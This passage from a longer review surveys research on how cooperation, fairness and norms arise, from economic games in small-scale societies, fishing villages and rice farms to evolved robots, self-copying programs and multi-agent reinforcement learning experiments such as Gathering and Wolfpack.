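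Within a society, people who worked for wages or sold crops mostly offered no more than their neighbours did, and age, sex, schooling and wealth rarely made a difference either. People seem to have followed the practice of their group, however much they themselves traded. If trading directly taught people to be fair, those who traded more should have offered more.

Some participants saw a practice from their own society in the game. The Orma compared a game about contributing to a common fund to the *harambee*, a collection they hold for a new school or road, and gave 58 per cent of their money on average. Among the Au, many proposers offered more than half, and many responders rejected these offers. Accepting a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt, and the giver may ask for repayment at an awkward time.

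Players may make high offers only to avoid rejection. The *dictator game* removes that motive, because the other player must accept whatever the first gives. Average offers fell from 44 to 31 per cent among the Orma, from 33 to 20 per cent among the Hadza, and from 37 to 32 per cent among the Tsimane. Players therefore still gave most of what they had offered when they could be rejected, although they may have cared what the experimenter thought of them. In daily life the Hadza share meat partly because they fear the consequences of refusing, and hunters sometimes wait outside the camp until dark to sneak meat home.

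Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, repeated the work with 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. They replaced the market ranking with the share of calories that a household buys. When this share was 20 percentage points higher, offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher. Christians and Muslims offered roughly 6 to 10 points more than other participants, though this estimate was less certain in the dictator game.

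People in larger communities were also more willing to pay to punish low offers. This fits the earlier reputation model, because members of a larger community know less about each other's past behavior and have to rely more on punishment.

Markets are not always associated with prosocial behaviour. *Social Value Orientation and Capitalism in Societies* reports that prosocial people predominated in a rural part of Bangladesh and competitive people in the capital, Dhaka. City life may teach people both to deal fairly with strangers and to want to outdo them. These tendencies can coexist, since *Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* reports that more competitive individuals were also more cooperative.

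### Fishing alone or in crews

The fifteen societies differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of livelihood. *Ode to the sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2014) makes a narrower comparison between Brazilian fishing villages that are about 50 kilometres apart and have similar incomes. On a lake, fishermen go out alone in small boats. On the coast, the waves, currents and heavier fish require large boats and nets that one person can't handle, so fishermen work in crews of two to eight, usually with the same companions. Each crew member could let the others do most of the pulling.

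The researchers recruited 219 people from the lake and 102 from the coast to play several games for money.

| Measure | Lake | Sea |
|---|---|---|
| Share of own money sent to a partner in a trust game | 29% | 40% |
| Share that the partner returned | 33% | 44% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 28% | 40% |
| Contribution to a fund shared by three players | 35% | 42% |
| Donation to an orphanage outside their society | 38% | 46% |
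| Players who cooperated in a Stag Hunt | 32% | 50% |

Some of these differences may reflect accurate expectations rather than different motives. In the trust game, the experimenter tripled whatever a player sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Lake fishermen returned about a third of what they received, so each point sent to them brought back 0.98 points on average, compared with 1.3 among sea fishermen. A lake fisherman who sent little because he expected no profit was therefore right about his neighbours.

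The Stag Hunt results are harder to explain in this way. Cooperating paid 10 if the partner also cooperated and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice always paid 7. Cooperating therefore had the higher expected payoff only if more than 70 per cent of partners cooperated. Only half of the sea fishermen did, so the expected payoff from cooperating was 5, less than the safe choice paid. Sea fishermen did not take more risks than lake fishermen in a simple lottery, so those who cooperated probably either overestimated how many partners would cooperate or wanted to cooperate anyway.

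The donations are the best evidence of a motive. The orphanage could not repay anyone, no partner's choice affected the outcome, and the experimenters turned their backs while people decided. In terms of the earlier test for a value, the sea fishermen's generosity extended to a new task and new recipients, and persisted without the usual incentive.

Gneezy and colleagues found little sign that sociable people had chosen the sea and solitary people the lake. They met no fisherman who had moved from one setting to the other, and the differences remained when they excluded everyone who had moved to a village after starting to fish. In a related 2013 study of these villages, they found that lake fishermen were more willing than sea fishermen to compete individually, though not in teams. That difference emerged with work experience, which suggests that the work itself had shaped the fishermen.

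To check for other differences between the villages, the researchers also asked women who did not fish to donate. Twenty women from the lake gave 27 per cent, and 34 from the coast gave 24 per cent. This suggests that the difference between the fishermen came from their work on the boats rather than from the villages, and that the crews' norms had not spread to the rest of the community. With only 54 women, however, the researchers could easily have missed a gap as small as the fishermen's.

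The main comparison has weaknesses too. It included only three coastal villages, so something peculiar to one of them could explain part of the result. Sea fishermen played all the games in one sitting, while lake fishermen played them in two sessions months apart. About a quarter of the lake participants were women, compared with almost none of the sea participants. After adjusting for sex, age, education and income, the gap in an overall index of cooperation fell from 8 points to 6.

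### Rice and wheat

Rice paddies need about twice as much labour as wheat fields, and rice farmers have to share irrigation water. In 2014, Thomas Talhelm and colleagues argued that these demands created close mutual obligations among rice farmers and made southern China less individualistic than the wheat-growing north. They tested 1,162 students, most of whom had presumably never farmed rice or wheat themselves.

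Critics objected to the sampling, the measurements and the treatment of history. Ruan, Xie and Zhang (2014), in *Does Rice Farming Shape Individualism and Innovation?*, pointed out that one province supplied 142 of the 515 students in the test of individualism, and that three provinces had only one student each in the test of loyalty. For both traits, the effect of rice was no longer significant after they controlled for income and past disease. The test of individualism compared the sizes at which students drew themselves and their friends, and these sizes varied between test sites even among students from the same province.

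In separate commentaries on *Large-scale psychological differences within China explained by rice vs. wheat agriculture*, Hu and Yuan (2015) objected to how the study grouped other crops with wheat, and Roberts (2015) noted that it did not directly control for historical relations. Neighbouring provinces, like related species, may resemble each other because of shared ancestry.

Two state farms in Ningxia, in northern China, come closer to a real experiment. The government founded them in the 1950s, 56 kilometres apart, on land that hardly anyone had farmed. It sent veterans, ordinary citizens and young people to work there, apparently without considering who would suit which farm. One farm could flood its fields. Most of the other farm lies 50 to 100 metres above the Yellow River, where large-scale irrigation would cost too much, so that farm grew wheat.

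Talhelm and Dong (2024), in *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, tested 234 farmers, most of whom had grown up on the farms. Only one was born in a province that mainly grows rice. When the farmers drew themselves and their families as circles, those on the rice farm exaggerated the size of their own circle less than the others did. They were also more likely to pair a picture of a rabbit with one of a carrot, which it eats, rather than with one of a cat, which is also an animal.

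The third test is the most relevant to cooperation. The farmers imagined doing business with a friend and with a stranger, each of whom was honest in one version and dishonest in another. They could pay to reward or punish the other person. Bothَ groups' treatment of the friend was compared with their treatment of a stranger who had behaved the same way, and rice farmers favoured the friend by about $24 more than wheat farmers did. In an earlier study, the same comparison showed a $50 difference between Singapore and the United States.

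About two-thirds of the difference between the farms came from rice farmers punishing the dishonest stranger more harshly. Depending on others may therefore make people more loyal to those they know without making them kinder in general. The sea fishermen's donations suggest broader cooperation, although the two studies used very different tests.

The effects were modest, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18, so the farm accounted for only 2 or 3 per cent of the variation between individuals. The difference in the drawings was not significant when farmers drew friends instead of family, and the difference in the picture test appeared only after adjusting for characteristics such as age. Talhelm and Dong had not registered their analysis in advance. Most importantly, the study compared only two farms, so testing more farmers could show that the farms differ but not that rice is the reason. An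 unusual group of founders or managers could have had the same effect.

Since 2000, water shortages have forced the rice farm to rotate about a third of its farmers onto dry crops each year. Farmers who had grown no rice that year gave much the same answers as those who had. The community's practice seemed to matter more than an individual's recent experience, as with trade in the small-scale societies. Talhelm could not say how people pass this culture on. In Scientific American's *Does Rice Farming Lead to Collectivist Thinking?*, he suggested values, parenting, schooling and institutions, and suspected "a little of all of it".

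### Threat and strict norms

Societies also differ in how strictly they enforce their norms. In a 2011 study, the psychologist Michele Gelfand and colleagues asked 6,823 people in 33 nations how many social norms they were expected to follow, how clear these were and how strongly others disapproved of breaking them. Pakistan and Malaysia were among the strictest, or *tightest*, nations, while Ukraine and the Netherlands were among the *loosest*. Tighter nations had generally faced more food shortages, natural disasters, disease and territorial conflict. Tightness also correlated with population density in 1500 (r = 0.77).

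Gelfand's explanation is that people facing a threat need to coordinate. Suppose enforcing a rule uses 2 units of a village's resources, while a breach destroys 1 unit in an ordinary year and 10 during a flood. Enforcement would waste resources in ordinary years but be worthwhile in a village that floods often.

The evidence is only correlational, and neighbouring nations share much of their history. Questionnaires are also a weak way to compare cultures. Talhelm and Dong avoided them because they often miss differences between East and West that appear in people's behaviour. In 2020, Talhelm and Alexander English reported tighter norms in societies that had historically farmed rice, so the effect of danger is hard to separate from the effect of depending on neighbours.

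Even if threat makes norms stricter, it won't necessarily make people more cooperative, because punishment can sustain almost any rule. A dangerous environment might lead a group to enforce fair sharing or hostility to outsiders.

### What children learn from others

If a group's practice matters more than individual experience, children must learn it from the people around them. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On tasks about space, quantity and causes, children and chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a gesture, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about half that.

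This favours the cultural intelligence hypothesis over the idea that people are cleverer at everything. It is weaker evidence against the Machiavellian account, because understanding others helps in competing with them as well as in learning from them. However, the children had a particularly large advantage in copying solutions, which the cultural account predicts more directly. As with the lemur tests, the main objection is that all the testers were human, so the apes had to learn from another species.

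Baimel, Juda and colleagues (2021), in *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?*, designed a game in which the two accounts make different predictions. A child divides four stickers between two baskets, and an adult partner takes one basket and leaves the other for the child. If the partner is greedy, the child does best with an even split, because a split of three and one leaves the child with one sticker. If the partner always takes the smaller share, three and one is better for the child than an even split.

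The 280 children, aged three to seven, first watched another adult play three rounds with the same partner. They could use what they saw to predict the partner's behaviour or copy the player. When a box hid the stickers during the demonstration, 62 per cent of children began with an even split. That share rose to 91 per cent after children saw even splits and fell to 28 per cent after they saw uneven ones, whether the partner had been generous or greedy. Children who copied the uneven split with a greedy partner lost one sticker per round, but most still had not switched after several rounds.

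The adult player also did some pointless things, such as tapping each sticker twice. Children who were better at working out what other people think copied fewer of these actions, but they were not reliably better at winning stickers. They seem to have used their understanding of others to learn selectively rather than to outwit the partner, which favours the cultural hypothesis.

The experiment is more informative about how young children approach a new situation than about why human intelligence evolved. The children may have thought the uneven split was one of the rules, since an adult had just shown them how to play and was still in the room. All of them lived in or around Vancouver. Baimel and colleagues also tested a narrow version of the Machiavellian hypothesis that covers outwitting opponents but little of managing alliances. Strategic play might develop later, though within this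 age range older children were more likely than younger ones to copy the uneven split.

### What carries over to machines

The Brazilian study suggests that agents that depend on each other's work might also become more cooperative in other tasks. But Byrnes's objection about childhood applies to the workplace too, because fishermen join their first crew with motives that evolution and upbringing have already given them. They can feel ashamed of slacking and want their companions' respect, and working in a crew may strengthen these motives. A neural network that starts without them might learn only when to pull on a net.

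Group practice can influence individuals only if they learn from each other. An agent that learns only from its own rewards would, if it moved from rice to wheat, gradually adopt whatever behaviour brought the most reward with wheat. An agent that also imitates others could keep the group's norms for longer, but it would copy harmful norms as readily as helpful ones. Language models learn from human writing and might acquire norms in this way without any reward for following them. Those norms could include the rice farmers' harshness towards strangers as well as the sea fishermen's generosity.

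Researchers can run an experiment on machines that they cannot run on people. They could start with hundreds of identical networks, randomly assign half to fish alone and half to fish in crews, and test whether the networks give anything to a recipient that can never repay them. If the networks trained in crews gave no more than the others, the Brazilian findings could still be correct, because working in a crew may strengthen existing social motives without being able to create them.

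## Simulated evolution: neural networks, robots and programs

Simulated evolution allows controlled experiments on whole populations over many generations. A computer creates a population of random neural networks or programs, lets them interact and scores the results. High scorers leave more copies, each with a few random mutations, and the cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. In most of these experiments, individuals do not learn during their lives.

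The experimenter decides how closely partners are related, how much each action reduces fitness and who competes with whom. Repeating a run from new random networks shows which results follow from those settings and which are due to chance.

### Larger networks and less cooperation

Humphrey's ratchet works only if the advantage intelligence gives in dealing with others outweighs its disadvantages. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) tested this in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* with populations of 50 neural networks. Every network played a repeated game against every other. Its inputs were both players' payoffs from the previous round, and its output was its probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten neurons for calculation and ten more for remembering earlier states. Mutations added or removed these neurons. A network with none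 of them always repeated its first move.

Fitness was the average payoff per round minus a penalty for each neuron, so a larger network had to earn enough to cover its size. There were two games:

| Game | R | T | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The snowdrift game has the same order of payoffs as Chicken, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Nobody should cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a single round of the snowdrift game, cooperating and defecting earn the same when a quarter of the players cooperate.

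McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations, for a total of 50 million networks. Selection for larger networks was strongest when cooperation was rising above its single-round level or was already just above it. At that stage, networks benefited from distinguishing cooperators from defectors and treating them differently, which required neurons.

But larger networks did not make the population more cooperative on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rank correlation between average network size and the frequency of cooperation was −0.23. In the snowdrift game it was 0.009, which is statistically significant only because the comparison covered half a million generations. The snowdrift payoffs may have contributed to this result. Two players earn a combined 10 whether both cooperate or one exploits the other, so exploitation does not lower their total, and the game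 narrowly fails to meet the earlier definition of a social dilemma.

The populations went through cycles:

1. When almost everyone defects, small networks do best, because defecting every time requires no neurons.
2. Some networks begin to cooperate conditionally, much as tit-for-tat does. Once there are enough of them to benefit from each other, cooperation rises and larger networks spread.
3. When nearly everyone cooperates, a network that always cooperates earns as much as a conditional one and saves the cost of the neurons. Unconditional cooperators become common.
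4. Defectors exploit them, and cooperation collapses. So do "false cooperators", which cooperate at first and then switch to defecting.

Populations with larger networks reached the highest levels of cooperation, but their cooperation also swung more widely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the first networks to benefit from extra neurons cooperated only occasionally. Networks resembling tit-for-tat strengthened selection for size only after cooperation had become common.

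These results support Humphrey's claim that social life can favour intelligence, and they show that this intelligence can be used to exploit others. They do not show that social agents always need larger networks. In the simulations reported in *Shrunken Social Brains?*, social agents with small networks matched the neural complexity of solitary agents with larger ones. A reliable companion may take over some tasks that a solitary agent has to do itself, whereas McNally and colleagues' networks faced opponents that might exploit them.

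### Why reciprocity may never appear

The networks in that experiment received payoffs as ready-made inputs and had only one decision to make. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, made reciprocity harder to evolve. Two simulated robots foraged in the same arena, and one occasionally got stuck. It came free five times faster if its partner helped, but the partner lost foraging time. An input neuron recorded how often the partner had helped in the past.

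With unrelated partners, reciprocity did not evolve in any of ten runs of 2,000 generations. André and Nolfi then bred reciprocators by rewarding conditional help directly, and added about one of them per generation to other evolving populations. Reciprocity persisted in all 15 of these runs. The environment could sustain reciprocity, but small mutations did not lead to it. Even the reciprocator most similar to a selfish forager differed from it in 15 places in the network. The partial reciprocators that mutation produced were poor foragers. Some attended so closely to their partner that they neglected food, and others collided with their partner and could not get away.

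Ordinary skills improve step by step because each improvement brings a benefit. A better way of reciprocating brings none until other robots reciprocate too.

### Helpful and misleading lights

*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) examined when robots inform each other and when they mislead. The researchers simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both gave off red light, and a robot could distinguish them only at close range. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but attracting other robots to the food could keep a robot from feeding, because only eight could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

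The researchers varied kinship and the level of selection. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The next generation descended either from the best 200 of the 1,000 robots or from all the robots in the best 20 of the 100 colonies. The researchers ran each combination in 20 separate populations for 500 generations, and repeated the runs with the blue lights disabled.

| Colony | Best robots selected | Best colonies selected |
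|---|---|---|
| Ten clones | lights improved foraging | lights improved foraging, and colonies did best |
| Ten unrelated robots | lights misled others and reduced foraging | lights improved foraging |

Misleading signals evolved only when robots were unrelated and competed as individuals. These robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations the others still moved towards blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved before the deception. Early robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, most of the blue light came from there. Following it helped robots find food until robots evolved to shine elsewhere and draw competitors away. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, so the receivers may have been adapting to the deception.

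The misleading light meets the definition of functional deception, but the robots could hardly have intended to deceive. Thirty connections ran directly from their sensors to their wheels and light, with nothing in between that could represent what another robot believed. On Mitchell's ranking, as *Catch me if you can* describes it, the light is at the same level as a mouse freezing when it smells a predator. The light doesn't suggest spite either, since a robot that drew others away had more room to feed.

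Among the clones selected by colony, the same pressures produced two opposite conventions. In 12 populations, the clones evolved to light up near food and approach blue light, while in 8 they lit up near poison and mostly avoided blue light. Populations with the first convention scored about a third higher, but none switched in the last 200 generations, because changing the signal or the response alone would have ruined communication.

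Kinship has a similar effect in living organisms. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a selection experiment with microbes in which cooperative signalling broke down as relatedness fell.

### Why the robots never went completely dark

A robot can also mislead its competitors by withholding information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, used nearly the same arena, with unrelated robots selected individually. In one experiment, they forced the robots to flash at random. As more robots found the food, blue light became concentrated around it, and the others evolved to follow the light.

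In the second experiment, the flashing could evolve. Mitri and colleagues measured how well the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). This measure rose to 0.12 by generation 16. Robots that shone near the food then had to share it with the other robots they attracted, so selection favoured those that stayed dark there. The measure fell sharply over the next 30 generations.

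The robot population never entirely stopped lighting up near food. As fewer robots did so, the light became a poorer guide to where the food was, and robots responded to it less. A robot that still lit up near food therefore attracted fewer competitors, and selection against this behaviour became too weak to remove the new mutations that caused it. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time.

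Mitri and colleagues checked this by cutting the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through. The robots then lit up about a third less often near the food, but their light revealed just as much, because they had become better foragers and more of them were there. Even under steady pressure to conceal information, a population can include both individuals that don't signal and others that signal often, so an observer who tested only a few of these robots could easily misjudge the rest.

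### Sharing among clones

Biologists can rarely measure how much an act of help harms an animal or benefits its relatives. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) could set both amounts. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward c or give up the item so that the other seven split a reward b. The researchers set relatedness through the number of clones in each group. For example, a group with three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third had a relatedness of about 0.25.

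They tested five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), using 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Sharing spread whenever relatedness exceeded c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and nearly vanished when relatedness was lower. When the two were equal, sharing brought neither gain nor loss, so its average level stayed near the initial 50 per cent, although individual populations drifted far above or below that by chance.

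This test was stricter than it may appear, because theorists usually derive the rule by assuming that mutations have small, independent effects. In the robots, many mutations had large effects, and in nearly 60 per cent of the cases examined, a mutation's effect depended on the robot's other genes. But the experimenters built in part of the result by fixing the rewards so that one robot's sharing never changed the value of another's, which is seldom true in nature. *The inclusive fitness controversy* adds that the rule in its most general form covers all natural selection, so philosophers and biologists disagree about how much it explains.

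In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) let agents live and reproduce in a continuous simulated world without an explicit fitness score. Parents evolved to feed their infants when it was hard for the young to survive alone, but whether this behaviour could spread depended on a combination of recognising relatives and living near them. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for reinforcement learners, in which an agent's reward includes the payoffs of others in proportion to their relatedness.

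Kinship matters less when a task requires teamwork. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes experiments in which robots collected tokens. Heavy tokens took more than one robot to push and rewarded the whole group, while light tokens rewarded only the robot that pushed them. When all the tokens were heavy, the robots evolved to push them together. When there were also light tokens, unrelated robots concentrated on those, but related robots still moved the heavy ones. The Brazilian sea fishermen, who cannot handle their nets alone, resemble the robots that had only heavy tokens.

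### Programs that steal and overwrite

In most of the robot experiments, researchers scored the robots and the computer copied the highest scorers. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) left reproduction to the programs themselves. They started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an old microprocessor. There was no command for reproducing, so a program could multiply only by writing its own code over another program.

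In each round, every program received 24 units of energy, up to 255, and the computer joined it to a partner in a loop of 64 bytes. Both programs ran at once and could change any part of the loop. Each instruction used 1 unit of energy, and a program's chance of taking the next turn was its share of the pair's energy. A program with 200 units paired with one with 100 would begin with a two-thirds chance. At the end of the round, the computer cut the loop in half and returned both halves to the population.

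One instruction let a program steal from its partner, but a fifth of the stolen energy was lost. Suppose that a program copies itself in 11 steps, as an efficient handwritten one can, and that a theft takes 16 units. Its energy then changes as follows:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

The choice of whether to steal is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Stealing stayed rare in the main experiments, which lasted six million rounds. Standard theory would predict widespread theft, because partners met at random and could not remember each other.

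One reason is that thieves can run out of energy before they finish copying themselves. Two programs with no reserves have 48 units between them. If a thief takes δ units for every byte it writes, each step uses up 1 + 0.2δ, and it fails when

11(1 + 0.2δ) > 48,

which means when δ is above about 17. Programs that don't steal, by contrast, build up reserves over many rounds. Those reserves give them more turns, and they can use the turns to overwrite a thief before it has finished. In an encounter that Jha and colleagues recorded, the program that did not steal erased its partner's stealing instruction and then began copying itself into the space.

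Theft also harms the thief's own descendants. When a thief reproduces, its copy overwrites the partner and inherits whatever energy the partner had left, so the thief has taken energy from its own copy and wasted a fifth of it.

Waste is not the whole explanation, because in a version where stealing was easier to evolve, about a fifth of the programs stole whether theft preserved 25 per cent of the energy or 95 per cent. By the same calculation, a thief at 95 per cent would run out of energy only if δ were above 67, and the largest amount tested was 64.

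Jha and colleagues used a simpler model to show that the timing of reproduction matters too. Two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one replaces the other. The agent with more energy is more likely to replace its partner. If the odds depend on energy after the game, the energy gained by defecting helps defectors take over. If they depend on energy before the game, cooperators take over. Cooperators also take over if the replacement happens before the game, since the two players are then identical, which amounts to complete assortment even though agents meet at random. When the timing could evolve as well, cooperators took over unless mutual defection increased the pair's energy, in which case cooperators still kept a substantial share of the population.

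Random pairing worked less well when some locations supplied more energy than others. The programs stayed simple and had little energy. When they interacted only with their four neighbours, efficient copiers evolved in the energy-rich areas and later spread to the poor ones.

In another experiment, the programs could earn energy by solving sums, either alone or by adding their own number to their partner's. Two programs that both solved the joint sum earned 144 units each, against 120 each if both worked alone. But a program that worked alone while its partner solved the joint sum earned 168 and left the partner with 48. Most programs still evolved to solve the joint sum, though they solved fewer sums of either kind when free energy was plentiful. Joint solutions became much rarer when programs had to find their own way of communicating their numbers, so those that failed to cooperate may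 have been unable to.

Stealing spread through much of the population in one variant, where programs with more than 128 units received no free energy and the richer program always went first. This was probably because draining a rich partner made that partner eligible for free energy again, so theft could increase the pair's total.

Jha and colleagues call programs cooperative if they do not steal while copying themselves, and they acknowledge that such programs are not necessarily harmless. These programs do not always meet the earlier definition of cooperation, which requires leaving a partner better off than defection would. If a program spares its partner's energy but then erases the partner, the partner does not benefit, because the energy goes to the erasing program's copy. The experiment is better evidence that waste and the mechanics of reproduction can limit theft than that programs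 evolve to help each other.

### Conflict between groups

Competition between groups can also produce cooperation within them. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) models individuals who inherit a tendency to make a certain effort for their group, to their own disadvantage. If all n members make the same effort x, the group's strength is n^α·x, where α measures how well they work together. At α = 1 their efforts add up, and at higher values the group's strength exceeds the sum.

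Some groups face nature, for example when they hunt or defend themselves against predators. Let b be the benefit to each member, c the cost of effort and X₀ the strength at which a group succeeds half the time. Effort evolves only if

(b / cX₀) × n^(α − 1) > 1.

For a group of eight with b = c = 1 and X₀ = 2, this requires α to be above 4/3. Eight members working together must then achieve more than 16 times as much as one member alone, or more than twice the sum of their separate efforts. If they can't, everyone free-rides and the group does nothing.

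Other groups compete for a fixed amount of resources, and each group's share depends on its strength relative to the rest. Some effort always evolves in these groups, because a group that makes a little effort beats groups that make none. Roughly one member of each group does nearly all the work when α is low, while everyone contributes when it is high.

Better collaboration also gives a group an advantage over its neighbours, so α can evolve. According to Gavrilets's approximate formula, α can evolve in groups of eight if each unit of it lowers fitness by less than about 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, α rises to about 1.6, which is enough for the group in the example above to start hunting together as well. Gavrilets concludes that our ancestors probably learned to collaborate in conflicts with other groups and only later applied the ability to nature.

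That sequence is a hypothesis about human history, and the model can show only that it is plausible. Groups in the model also have no way to make peace. They would all benefit from it, since equal groups receive equal shares however hard they fight. Designers may find it easier to get teamwork by scoring teams against each other than by giving them a hard common task, but the teamwork then evolves as a means of defeating others.

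### From behaviour to motives

Gavrilets links the model to people's innate preference for working together, but each simulated individual has only an effort and an ability. Selection in the robot experiments likewise acted only on what the robots did.

One of André and Nolfi's experiments resembles a test for a value. They started ten populations with robots that always helped a stuck partner, and made the partners unrelated. Helping declined rapidly over the generations, which shows that selection had to keep favouring the behaviour for it to persist. We can learn little from this about any individual helper, because helping declined when helpers left fewer descendants than robots that kept foraging, and no individual stopped helping.

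An experimenter could test an individual robot that had evolved among clones by pairing it with a stranger. The robot would probably keep helping, but that would mean little, because its network received no information about kinship. Waibel and colleagues' robots could not distinguish clones from strangers either, so in mixed groups they shared with both. Their generosity also could not be tested on a new task, because they could only drive around and decide whether to share what they had delivered.

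Models are more informative about motives when they represent them separately from behaviour and success. In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, individuals inherit a psychology that affects how much they care about social norms. This concern is part of their utility function, which describes what they try to achieve, while selection acts on fitness. The model extends earlier work by Gavrilets and Richerson. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, that work found that a capacity to internalise norms can evolve both when groups face environmental challenges and when they fight their neighbours. It assumed that individuals could already learn norms through reinforcement. Such models can therefore show when selection strengthens a motive for following norms, but not whether the motive would arise in a network that initially had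 no capacity for it.

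## Reinforcement learning from scratch: scarcity, teamwork and deception

Unlike the evolved robots, which inherited their behaviour, a reinforcement learner starts with a random policy and changes it during its lifetime. Experimenters can therefore set how scarce food is or how much teamwork is worth, then watch the same agent become aggressive or helpful.

### Why AI researchers borrowed the social brain hypothesis

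An agent learns little if its environment soon runs out of new problems. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a solitary version of the board game Go. A lone player who wants to surround as much territory as possible only has to place stones along the edge of the board. Once the player discovers this, there is nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent makes the game challenging enough to have occupied people for thousands of years.

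Their term *autocurriculum* means a sequence of challenges that learners create for each other. When one player improves, the other's old tactics stop working, so it looks for new ones, which changes the first player's situation. This could solve what they call the "problem problem", the need for researchers to keep inventing new tasks by hand. They cite Humphrey's theory of intellect as an example from nature.

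An autocurriculum can also cycle through strategies without progress, as when rock-paper-scissors players keep changing their strategy but never get any better. Self-play systems usually guard against this by also training against many older versions of themselves. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that arms races between two players with opposed interests also tend to run out of novelty as both become skilled. They expect more from settings in which agents also form relationships, learn from each other and combine into larger units.

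The presence of other agents may not be enough to prompt invention either. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that a hundred capable agents who could talk to each other in a realistic simulated world would invent much unless that world gave them a reason to. Their simulation, Fruit Market, gives agents a reason to trade because some can produce goods that others want. The agents learned to trade, and prices mostly moved in line with economic theory. Some agents became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive.

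All of this concerns ability rather than values, since a merchant has to find partners who gain from a deal but doesn't have to care whether they do. The biological support is also weaker than Johanson and colleagues suggest, because they rely on a correlation between group size and brain size in primates that DeCasien and colleagues had failed to confirm in 2017.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

The clearest evidence about dispositions comes from two games that Leibo and colleagues built in 2017. In the first, Gathering, two players collect apples and can shoot each other with a beam. Two hits remove a player for a while, and the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself during that time. Pairs of programs learned to shoot each other, especially when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

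After 40 million steps of training, the researchers counted how often each program fired while both were in play. The programs fired less when apples reappeared too quickly for one player to collect them all, because removing the other player then brought no advantage. The differences between environments appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

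In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain radius is rewarded, and each gets more if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger, and also when the radius was larger. The effect of the radius may be partly an artifact, because more chance encounters count as teamwork when the radius is larger. But the wolves did learn to coordinate. Some found each other first and then hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before catching it.

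Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to larger networks more easily learning the harder behaviour, which is aggression in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Hitting a moving rival in Gathering takes more skill than picking apples, which requires almost no attention to the other player. In Wolfpack, joint hunting takes coordination, whereas a lone wolf can ignore its partner. Payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference, because both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

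More patient agents, which gave more weight to later rewards, were less cooperative in both games. In Gathering, patience made shooting more attractive because a shot takes time immediately and brings extra apples only later. The theory of repeated games might suggest the opposite result, since concern for the future sustains cooperation when partners return favours, but these agents had not learned to do so.

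Neither game shows that the agents acquired values. Leibo and colleagues matched programs trained in harsh and easy environments against each other only to estimate payoffs. Testing for a value would have required counting how often programs trained in a poor orchard kept firing in a rich one. The wolves could learn teamwork without any concern for each other, because a wolf that waits for its partner earns more reward for itself.

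### From shared orchard to private territory

The order in which agents learn things also matters in Perolat and colleagues' orchard game, where groups of twelve gathered apples and could fire a beam that removed a player for 25 steps. At first the agents gained nothing from shooting, so they soon stopped. After about 900 episodes they began to strip the orchard, but they rediscovered the beam only around episode 1,500, first when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. An experimenter who stopped after 900 episodes would have described a peaceful and prosperous group, because the agents had not yet learned how to do harm.

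The shooting helped the harvest recover, and when the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. When only one of the twelve could shoot, it drove the others out of a small territory and harvested the apples there sustainably, while the rest mostly exhausted the land left to them. With the others excluded, the shooter was in the same position as an agent with an orchard to itself, so it had not learned restraint towards others.

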